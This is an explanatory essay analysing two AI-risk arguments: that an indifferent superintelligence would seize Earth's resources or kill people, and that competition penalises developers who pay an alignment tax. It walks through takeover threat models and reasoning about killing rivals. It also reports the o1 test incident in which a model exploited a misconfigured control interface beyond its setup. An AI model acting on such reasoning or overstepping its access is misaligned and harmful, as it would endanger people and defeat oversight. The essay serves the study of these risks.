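# Why an indifferent AI would not pay to keep humans alive, and how competition penalises those who pay

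## The two claims and what each one assumes

One of the oldest arguments in AI safety is that a very capable AI could kill everyone without disliking anyone. People need land, food, warmth and sunlight. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people could put the same land and sunlight to other uses, and it would have no reason to leave them for people, even if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. A related argument is about competition between the companies that build AI, and perhaps later between the AI systems themselves. Protecting people takes money or time, or reduces performance, so developers and systems that do it may lose ground to those that do not.

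The first argument, the indifference claim, is mainly about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The second, the competition claim, also applies to much weaker systems, including those on sale today.

### Where the ideas come from

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions an early example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky suggested that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous proposition about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

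The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this kind of example into a general thesis. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in early 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation from March 2008, illustrated this with a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal includes nothing about power or people, but it can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because they make almost any goal easier to reach.

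The best-known sentence on the subject comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The mention of atoms is literal, because the AI in the chapter has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Later versions of the argument rely more on energy and sunlight, which people also need and which an AI could use with far less exotic machinery.

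*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside its search space, the set of moves and positions it looks through. That is right for an ordinary chess engine, which has no representation of a power switch, but Omohundro's robot models the world and plans in it. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a more useful criticism. It splits the thesis into a weak version, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong version, that it very likely would. It credits Omohundro with strong evidence for the weak version, but forecasting a catastrophe requires the strong one.

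The competition claim has separate roots in the 1990s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec described robot-run companies in space. In his scenario, recorded in Elon University's collection of predictions, one company goes out of business but leaves its research division running unsupervised. The division keeps its built-in drive to compete and be efficient, which leads to a runaway evolution of machines. In another entry in the collection, Moravec said in 1995 of a similar future, full of machine minds under competitive pressure, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions".

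Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) made both claims in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AIs could find better uses for the energy that supports human life. They also warned that evolutionary pressure would favour AIs that put resources into reproduction over AIs that support humans, and that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win an arms race.

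### What the indifference claim assumes

Set out as premises, the indifference claim is this:

1. The AI is powerful enough to choose what happens to people and to the resources they live on.
2. Its goals give no weight, positive or negative, to whether humans live.
3. Keeping people alive uses resources that the AI could use for its own goals.
4. Nobody makes the AI pay for taking those resources, and nobody pays it enough to leave them.

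If all four are true, the AI takes the resources and people die as a side effect.

The premise does not depend on how the AI gained its power. The usual story is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them, but people could also willingly hand an AI control of the economy and the armed forces.

An AI whose goals fit the description in the list is an indifferent AI. It would use no resources to harm people for the sake of it or to spare them, whereas a hostile AI would count human deaths as a gain and use resources to cause them. A farmer can plough a field with voles in it, or poison the voles to protect the crop, without bearing them any ill will. An indifferent AI could likewise kill people deliberately, because people who might switch it off would be an obstacle to its goals, whatever those goals were. Yudkowsky, Salamon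 and colleagues made the same distinction when they set aside science fiction's rebellion of resentful robots as the less plausible danger.

The premise about goals also depends on the difference between valuing something for itself and valuing it as a means. A cook keeps a sharp knife because it cuts, and replaces it when a better one comes along. The same cook may keep a grandmother's knife that cuts badly. The chess robot values staying on as a means, as the cook values the sharp knife. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the whole argument to the chess robot example. An indifferent AI could also value people as a means. Early on, it might need them to run power stations and chip factories, which would give it a reason to keep those people alive until machines did the work more cheaply. Much therefore depends on whether human labour could go on earning a subsistence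 wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

The claim does not apply to an AI with even a very small preference for human survival. Some authors call such a preference pseudokindness; slight caring is a plainer name. Whether slight caring is likely, and whether it would be enough to keep humans alive, are separate questions.

The cost in the third premise is an opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by using a resource one way instead of another. Someone who lets a friend live rent-free in a spare room gives up the rent a lodger would have paid. Similarly, a solar panel can't use sunlight that falls on a wheat field. A superintelligence would probably be giving up some industrial expansion, meaning the very fast growth of AI-run factories, energy collection and computing, first on Earth and then in space. The cost might be a minute share of everything the AI had,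 but that alone would not save anyone. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares the AI to a billionaire, whose fortune doesn't oblige him to give a stranger $77.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the claim a mathematical form. Their model divides the world into n regions, each with a state s. A single agent acts in every region. Its actions may need resources, and may use them up or produce more. The agent picks the plan that leads to the final state with the highest total utility:

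U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, so that nothing that happens there changes its total utility. Suppose the agent can draw resources from region i and recover at least what it uses to do so, as a solar panel generates the energy that went into making it. Suppose also that the resources gained allow an outcome in the other regions that is better by some amount g > 0 than the best one possible without them. Then every optimal plan draws resources from region i. If the agent does care about the region, but its utility there can vary by at most Δ, it still draws on the region whenever g is greater than Δ. For an indifferent agent Δ is zero, so any gain is enough.

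This result is weaker than it may look, because an AI could satisfy the theorem by drawing some resources from a region without stripping it bare, for instance by putting a few solar panels in an empty desert. The stripping appears in a toy example, where each region is a row of m cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a used-up cell. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, or use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. It gains from 1s everywhere except in the human region. As long as the other regions have at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the human region, or all but one, because the agent always has another 0 to flip. Extinction thus depends on the assumption, only partly stated in the list of premises, that the AI never runs out of uses for more resources. That assumption would fail for some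 goals. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this debate took place, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, and regions that affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that neither assumption is realistic and that the mathematics is simple. The model is mainly useful for showing which objections would have to succeed for its conclusion to fail. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere makes no difference, because the agent can take both the asteroids and the Earth. The Earth would be safe if taking its resources used up more than they were worth. Other critics, J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser,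 expected powerful AIs to cooperate with people because they would gain from trade. The model's agent trades only when trade brings in more than taking would, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that holds only if the agent is not much more powerful than all of humanity together.

Someone can accept that keeping humans alive has an opportunity cost for an indifferent AI without being alarmed. Yudkowsky once put a version of these premises to the economist Bryan Caplan, including the statement that a paperclip-making AI would end up with fewer paperclips if it left people alive. Caplan (2016) answered "Agree" to that one. But he did not believe that AI would gain capability very rapidly or pull far ahead of people, and he found un-nice AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. His doubt about speed looks weaker now, after the advances of the past few years. Lawfare's review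 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, found three questions still open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These questions all bear on whether an indifferent AI will ever be in a position to choose, rather than on what it would do then.

### What the competition claim assumes

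The competition claim has a shorter list:

1. Aligned behaviour has a cost.
2. Some rivals can avoid that cost.
3. The cost affects who grows.

If these assumptions hold, competitors that use resources to keep humans alive shrink over time relative to those that don't. The competitors may be companies or AI systems.

An aligned AI reliably acts as its developers and users intend, including by protecting people. The alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance needed to make an AI aligned, compared with an equally useful one that is not. Similarly, a restaurant spends extra time and money on safety with every meal, because it checks its fridges every few hours and throws out doubtful fish. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since nothing is paid to a government and the cost may be developers' time, extra computing or a weaker product. markovial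 and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two.

The framing owes much to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) organises its survey of the field around ways to reduce the tax. The alternative, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* page, which summarises Christiano's view, is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. A lower tax weakens the first premise on the list, and an agreement that binds everyone removes the second.

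The claim depends on the net cost of alignment work. Some of this work may pay for itself, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. How much of it does so is an empirical question.

The last premise is about selection, the process by which some kinds of AI or company become more common because they grow, sell or copy themselves better than others. Suppose diners cannot tell which restaurants on a street check their fish. The restaurants that skip the checks charge less, fill more tables and open second branches. After some years most meals on the street come from restaurants that skip the checks, even though no restaurant has changed how it operates. If the careful restaurants then drop their checks to keep up, that change in behaviour is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower safety to stay competitive until all are less safe than they would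 choose together. An inspector who closed restaurants that skip the checks would stop both processes, and so would giving diners a way to tell which restaurants check their fish.

Omohundro's 2008 talk makes a similar argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a clever rival can make money from these inconsistent preferences. Omohundro concluded that markets and natural selection push agents towards consistent pursuit of their goals. But an agent that values people and spends money on them is already pursuing its goals consistently. The competition claim also requires that such spending slows the agent's growth and that growth determines which agents survive. Dan Hendrycks later developed this step into a full evolutionary argument about AI.

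### Why one claim can be true without the other

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has only one agent, which strips the human region of its resources even though it has no competitors. A single superintelligence with no rivals would do the same if the premises of the indifference claim were true of it. A treaty that ended all competition between developers would not help people who already lived under such an AI.

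The competition claim can hold even if no AI is indifferent and no developer is careless. Suppose every AI company wants to protect people, and they disagree only about how many months of testing are enough. Companies that settle for two months release sooner than those that insist on six. If customers buy whatever is newest, the two-month companies earn more and can train larger models next time. The average amount of testing then falls, even though every company means well. The claim concerns only which companies gain ground, so it can be true even if nobody dies.

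The indifference claim assumes an AI that doesn't care about people, and competition is one reason to expect somebody to build one. Yudkowsky made this connection in 2024 in reply to the hope that a superintelligence would be easygoing and take only a little sunlight. Yudkowsky wrote that if OpenAI were content with such a system, Meta or a dozen startups would build a more profitable one.

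## Why an indifferent AI would refuse even a tiny cost

Someone with no interest in stamps spends nothing on them, even after winning the lottery. The indifference claim is that an AI with no interest in humans would likewise use none of its far greater resources to keep them alive.

### How an agent divides what it has

Suppose an agent has R units of resources and n things that it values for their own sake. It spends xᵢ units on the i-th of them, and the amounts add up to R. The total value it gets is

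V = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

The weight wᵢ is how much the agent cares about an end, and fᵢ is how much a given amount of spending achieves there. More spending always achieves more, but each extra unit achieves less than the one before. To get the most value, the agent moves units to wherever they would add most until no move would help. One more unit would then add the same value, λ, at every end the agent spends anything on. An end gets nothing if even its first unit would add less than λ.

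An agent with more resources has a lower λ, because it has already covered its best uses for them. It will therefore put resources into ends that an agent with fewer would ignore. If every f is a logarithm, for instance, the agent divides its resources in proportion to the weights. An end with a millionth of the total weight then gets a millionth of the resources, which is a large amount if the agent has enough. An end with zero weight gets nothing however much the agent has, because a unit used on it would add no value and would add some elsewhere.

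This reasoning holds only if λ stays above zero. An agent that already had everything it wanted would lose nothing by leaving a resource alone, so the rule would not predict what it would do. The rule also applies only to what an agent values as an end, and the agent may still use many resources on things that serve as means to its ends.

### The billionaire and the $77

Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. An AI that built a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors around the Sun, would give up that fraction of the Sun's output if it left a gap to keep the Earth lit. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight applies the same fraction to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH and had about $170 billion. The result is $77.18, and a stranger who asks Arnault for that sum should expect a refusal.

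Yudkowsky was answering an argument popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They held that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. The size of the Solar System explains only why sparing the Earth would take a small share of a superintelligence's resources. Arnault could certainly buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. An AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large Solar System, because it could support them on a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

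This succeeds as a reply to the argument from size. It gives no reason to think that an AI will actually place zero weight on people, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it does. Some readers still thought the billionaire was a poor choice of example. Commenters on Yudkowsky's *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right.

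The essay's partial answer is that Arnault could make fewer than three billion gifts of $77 before running out of money, and there are far more than three billion things to spend $77 on, so random generosity would probably miss any particular one. But people are hardly a random item on an AI's list, since they built it and live on the planet where it started. One commenter proposed a closer comparison, in which you start a company that makes $77 a year, Arnault takes it over against your will and builds it into a business making $170 billion a year, and you ask to keep receiving your $77 as a pension. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree, and many people would. He would presumably do so out of gratitude or a sense of fairness, though, and an indifferent AI has no such motive towards people. The example raises the separate question of whether an AI might care about them slightly.

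### The Sun, the biosphere and a second superintelligence

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives two answers about resources to people who expect an indifferent AI to mine asteroids instead. First, an AI that encloses the Sun or takes it apart will freeze the Earth without touching it. Second, as in the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, abundant resources elsewhere make no difference, because the AI can harvest both the Sun and the living matter on Earth, provided that the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

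Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as collecting ten days of sunlight on it. The AI could get this energy only once, but Soares argued that it would help the AI launch its probes slightly sooner. Because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, an earlier launch would let the probes reach slightly more of them. Paul Christiano, in a comment under the post, called the energy gain a rounding error. Both can be right, because an AI that places no value on people has nothing to weigh against even a tiny gain.

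Soares also argued that an AI would be safer without humans, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be able to threaten the first. He expected an AI to find it easier to kill everyone than to secure all its infrastructure against whatever people built next, or to watch them closely enough to stop them. This would give an AI a motive to kill people even if it had no use for the Earth's energy.

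Christiano replied that a moderately advanced civilisation would need much less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from people. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent AI guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what people use to stay alive. These estimates are plausible, but an indifferent AI would have to maintain the guards for as long as people existed, and killing people would end that need. It would therefore choose guarding only if killing took more resources.

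Killing people might well take more resources at first than leaving them alone. The zero-weight rule applies to harm as well as to help, so an indifferent AI will not spend even slightly more on killing people than it gains from their deaths. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that killing people would take no resources at all, since they could fight back. Defenders answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone could respond. The argument about rivals therefore depends on timing. People are most dangerous to an AI while it is still weak, which is also when an attack on them is most likely to fail. Later, an attack would take few resources, but so would ignoring people, and the decision would again depend on very small differences between the two.

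### People as a means to something else

Many hopeful proposals rely on people being useful to an AI. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans, because humans are good at simplifying things. Elon Musk's company xAI has planned to make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that people are a source of both.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer such proposals in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They use symmetry as their example because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, so readers are less likely to assume that valuing it leads to good outcomes. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels, so a superintelligence that valued symmetry might seem to have a reason to keep humans alive.

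An AI that valued symmetry could arrange the atoms of a human body far more symmetrically, and a factory designed for the purpose would produce more symmetrical objects than a civilisation that makes wheels among many other things. Even if the AI had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked human bodies near the top, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical people possible. The AI would do better by cloning the most symmetrical person it could find, or by engineering new ones. It would also keep them in compact storage that used few resources, because it could fit in more of them than if it let them move around freely.

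Farming already follows this pattern. People have no better way to produce eggs than keeping hens, and companies that cared mainly about the number of eggs kept the hens in miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Some farms treat chickens better because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. Farms will keep hens and cattle only until somebody finds a cheaper way to produce eggs and beef.

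Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy and free people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". This reasoning is sound for an AI that can build whatever it can design. If it values something other than people, it will look for the most efficient way to produce that thing. People would flourish as a side effect only if living people served its goal better than any alternative, the existing people served it better than any possible replacement, and freedom was the most efficient way of keeping them. The argument is much weaker for an early AI that still depends on human workers, because it might have to treat them well enough that they kept working.

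### Whether an AI would always want more

The zero-weight rule and the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares both assume an agent that never runs out of uses for resources. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the sunlight argument has the same gap. It assumes that at least one superintelligence "goes hard enough to eat all the sunlight", though others might take a few gigawatts and stop. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect at least one that would not stop.

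The main reason Yudkowsky and Soares give, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, is that one desire without a limit is enough to make an agent's desires as a whole unlimited. A person wants only so much oxygen, and nobody with enough air to breathe keeps stockpiling canisters. But the same person may also want to make the world better, and that desire has no obvious limit. In the formula for V, a single term that keeps growing is enough to keep λ above zero. They also argue that the more varied an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has no limit.

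They add that even a goal that sounds finite can absorb unlimited resources. An AI that wants only to paint one car red could spend more energy making sure the car is red, and then defending it against anyone who might repaint it. This example is less convincing than the argument about many goals, because it assumes that the AI values every increase in certainty, however small, above the effort of getting it. An AI that was satisfied with 99.9 per cent certainty would stop after painting and checking the car.

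The LessWrong essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* is the main challenge to the inference that a useful AI will always want more.

One argument is that an agent can be highly capable and consistent while caring about only part of the world. An ordinary chess engine, for example, considers only legal moves and plays far better than any human. A trading AI could likewise have a goal defined over its own actions, such as making the trade the best profit-seeker would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise making none.

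Yudkowsky makes the opposite point with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. A version that let its opponent have one or two would be no simpler to build. The two examples are compatible, because Stockfish is relentless within the game but does nothing outside it. Whether an AI is similarly confined depends on the tasks companies give it, and one that runs a business or looks for a cure for cancer has to act in the world at large. The LessWrong author concedes that the case for limited agents weakens near superintelligence, because people will want to give AIs broader tasks and will find it harder to check how they carry them out.

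Yudkowsky also cites an incident from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The testers asked the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed out the string. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but poor evidence of unlimited appetite, because the task had a definite end and the model used the extra access to finish it.

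*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers more general support. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are unknown, so it is as likely to favour one outcome as another. In this model, most possible goals give the agent a reason to seek power. But often nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals, so the result predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, as in the indifference claim. Even then, an AI could take control of the Earth without using it up, for instance to protect some modest project.

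Yudkowsky's first reply to the idea that some AIs might be easygoing is that somebody will build a more profitable one. Even without rivals, he argues, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. A mild version of this has already happened. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" in which the model left tasks unfinished.

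This reply works well against AIs that do too little to be worth paying for. It works less well against an AI that finishes every job and then stops. Such an AI could sell well, since customers who complain about half-written code are not asking for a program that seeks unlimited resources. The reply still has some force, because it needs only one developer, at any time, to build an AI with an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible. It also assumes that people can still build new AIs after the first superintelligence exists. An easygoing superintelligence might prevent that, but only by taking a close interest in what people do.

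The second reply is that a lazy AI may build a successor that isn't lazy. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Can we just make it lazy?*: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, say one with a 95 per cent chance of success. Building a tireless maximiser to do the job might offer 99 per cent, so a satisficer would accept that plan too. If building the maximiser also takes less effort than doing the job, a lazy agent has a reason to prefer it.

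The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows only that building a maximiser may be among a satisficer's many acceptable plans. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this at more length in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, but they mostly offer predictions. They expect that training an AI to be lazy would produce a "surface patch", and that the laziness would not survive as the AI grew and modified itself. They may be right, but nobody has tested this on a superintelligence.

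The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that builds something more capable than itself faces the same alignment problem that people do. Suppose a paperclip-making AI copies its own goal into a stronger successor. If the goal gives each AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will treat its maker as a competitor for steel. Even copying a goal exactly can therefore produce an enemy, so a sensible AI might decline to build a successor.

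Salib's argument is reassuring only if the AI sees the danger of a misaligned successor and cannot yet prevent it. A superintelligence might know how to align its successor and so have little to fear. An AI too lazy to do its own work may also be too lazy to check what its replacement wants. The successor argument is best treated as a reason to think laziness may not last. The variety of goals and the number of developers are stronger grounds for expecting an AI with unlimited wants.

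### Sharing a planet with other species

People share the world with millions of species whose goals have nothing to do with human goals, and they have not set out to exterminate most of them. Pigeons nest on office buildings, and moss grows on the roofs. If species with different goals so often coexist, perhaps an AI and humanity would too.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of chimpanzees. Both chimpanzee species are in danger of extinction, although hardly anyone hates them and many people work to protect them. Other people want timber and farmland, and they can take the land where chimpanzees live while keeping the land they already have. They argue that enough people are indifferent to chimpanzees, or nearly so, for the forest to be cleared.

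The pigeons and the chimpanzees differ mainly in what people gain by displacing them. Clearing every pigeon off every ledge would be tedious and bring almost no return, while clearing a forest is worth the effort. A species left alone for this reason is safe only while its home is not worth the trouble of taking, so it has no protection if taking it becomes easier. An AI that could easily cover the land with solar panels or block the sunlight would find far fewer places not worth taking than people do.

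## What it would cost to keep humans alive

How much an AI would give up by sparing people depends on how much of their environment it also preserves. Eight billion human bodies need far less energy than the Earth receives as sunlight. The largest loss may be time, because the AI would have to build its industry slowly enough for people to survive it.

### Sunlight and food

The Earth's share of the Sun's output is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun that passes through the Earth. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,370 kilometres, and D is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, the share is

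πR² / 4πD² = (R/D)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is the fraction behind Yudkowsky's $77. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get the same result. The Sun gives out 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the engineering study *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, so the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is more than 9,000 times the 18.35 terawatts (trillion watts) that people used in 2019.

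A Dyson sphere would in practice be a swarm of separate collectors, because a solid shell would be unstable. The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the fraction of sunlight given up by leaving a gap in the swarm that follows the Earth around the Sun. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so they would keep drifting into the gap and would have to turn edge-on or move aside. An AI could avoid this by leaving a permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit. Seen from the Sun, this gap is a thin ring as wide as the Earth, and it covers a fraction R/D of the sky, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. A permanent gap therefore gives up nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight as a moving one. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

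Both figures come from treating the Sun as a point. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, so a swarm close to it would need a wider gap to keep the whole Sun visible from Earth. At Mercury's distance, a permanent gap would take up about 0.7 per cent of the swarm. Most of the light passing through the gap would miss the Earth, but an AI could catch it with more collectors farther out.

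Keeping people alive without the rest of the planet takes much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes far more, because plants store only a little of the light that falls on them. If crops turned 1 per cent of that light into food, people would need 80 terawatts of sunlight, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. The Earth intercepts some 2,000 times as much.

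### Heat

An AI could make the Earth unlivable long before it enclosed the Sun. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano thought that rapid industrial growth wrecking the Earth's climate was a more likely and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. In a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarised in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, fusion plants multiply until the planet is too hot for people but not for factories.

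The physics is simple, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming ΔT with the formula

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / [(1 − A)S])^¼ − 1

Here T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin or 15°C. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Today Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which has almost no effect. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

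Balbi and Lingam take three danger levels from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse. At 12°C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and other mammals, and at about 42°C the planet could begin to lose its water to space. According to the formula, energy use would have to grow about 500-fold, 1,000-fold and 4,300-fold to reach these levels, assuming the energy comes from fuel. The formula probably underestimates warming. For one set of industrial regions it predicts 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

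A 1,000-fold increase takes only ten doublings. The physicist Damon Binder, interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, estimated that an economy with free machine labour could double about once a year, even on conservative assumptions. If energy use grew at the same rate, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for people after about a decade.

Nachtrieb and Smith assume slower growth and calculate a longer time. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. They take the 15 per cent from the recent growth in AI's electricity demand and apply it to all the energy the world uses, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. They also calculate that fuel would not run out first. Fusion plants could run on deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater, and the oceans hold enough for nearly 150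 years at that growth rate.

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that the extra heating is at most about 30 per cent of the power collected. But panels that supplied a large industry would cover the land where people grow food.

Moving the industry into space would remove most of this heat from the Earth, and an AI would eventually want to do this whether or not it cared about people, because factories also fail if they get hot enough. But a large enough swarm of collectors would heat the Earth too. Suppose a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit had a gap for sunlight and radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions. The Earth would receive about as much energy from the warm collectors as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. By the same formula,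 that would warm it by more than 50°C. To keep the Earth habitable, an AI would have to direct the waste heat away from it as well as leave a gap for sunlight.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but its warm machinery would heat the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere lay beyond the Earth's orbit. Even then, a complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140°C, according to Thompson's article on the research, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters suggested a partial sphere at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. If an AI had no easier way to keep the Earth cool, limiting itself to that partial sphere would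 mean giving up much more power than leaving a gap in a swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth.

### Delay

An AI that spared people would have to limit its industry on Earth while it built up elsewhere, which would slow its expansion. Christiano guessed that the slowdown would be closer to a month than a year. He put an AI's total gain from killing people at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that AIs would probably lose well below a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

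These figures for the length of the delay are informed guesses, but published cosmology lets us check how much of the universe a delay of any length would put out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a civilisation starting from Earth could never reach anything more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the expansion of space will carry it away too fast for even light to catch up.

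Measured against the galaxies, this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly one part in five billion. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and about three of them slip away each year. Slower spacecraft could reach fewer galaxies, but they would lose nearly the same proportion by waiting.

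An AI that waits a month loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what is reachable, or a quarter of a galaxy. It would lose a trillionth after two days and a billionth after between five and six years, so a month's delay falls well within Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth. Redwood Research's "well below a billionth" also holds, even for a year's delay.

The length of the delay is harder to check, because it depends on how fast industry grows. If sparing people held industry to a tenth of the size it would otherwise reach before moving off the planet, the expansion would fall behind by a little over three doublings. With a doubling every ten days, that is about a month. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it is more than three years, a loss of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate of a month may well be too short, but the loss would still be under a billionth.

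Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and some evidence casts doubt on that model. But the loss would be similar for an AI that never left the Solar System. The Sun will shine for about five billion more years, so an AI that starts collecting its light a year late loses about one part in five billion of what remains.

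An expanding AI would lose far more by delaying than by leaving the Earth its sunlight. Even a permanent gap for that sunlight would take only a small part of one star's light. The reachable universe holds at least 10²¹ stars, so a delay that put a quarter of a galaxy out of reach would lose the AI more than ten billion stars. A patient AI might still hardly notice that loss. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion.

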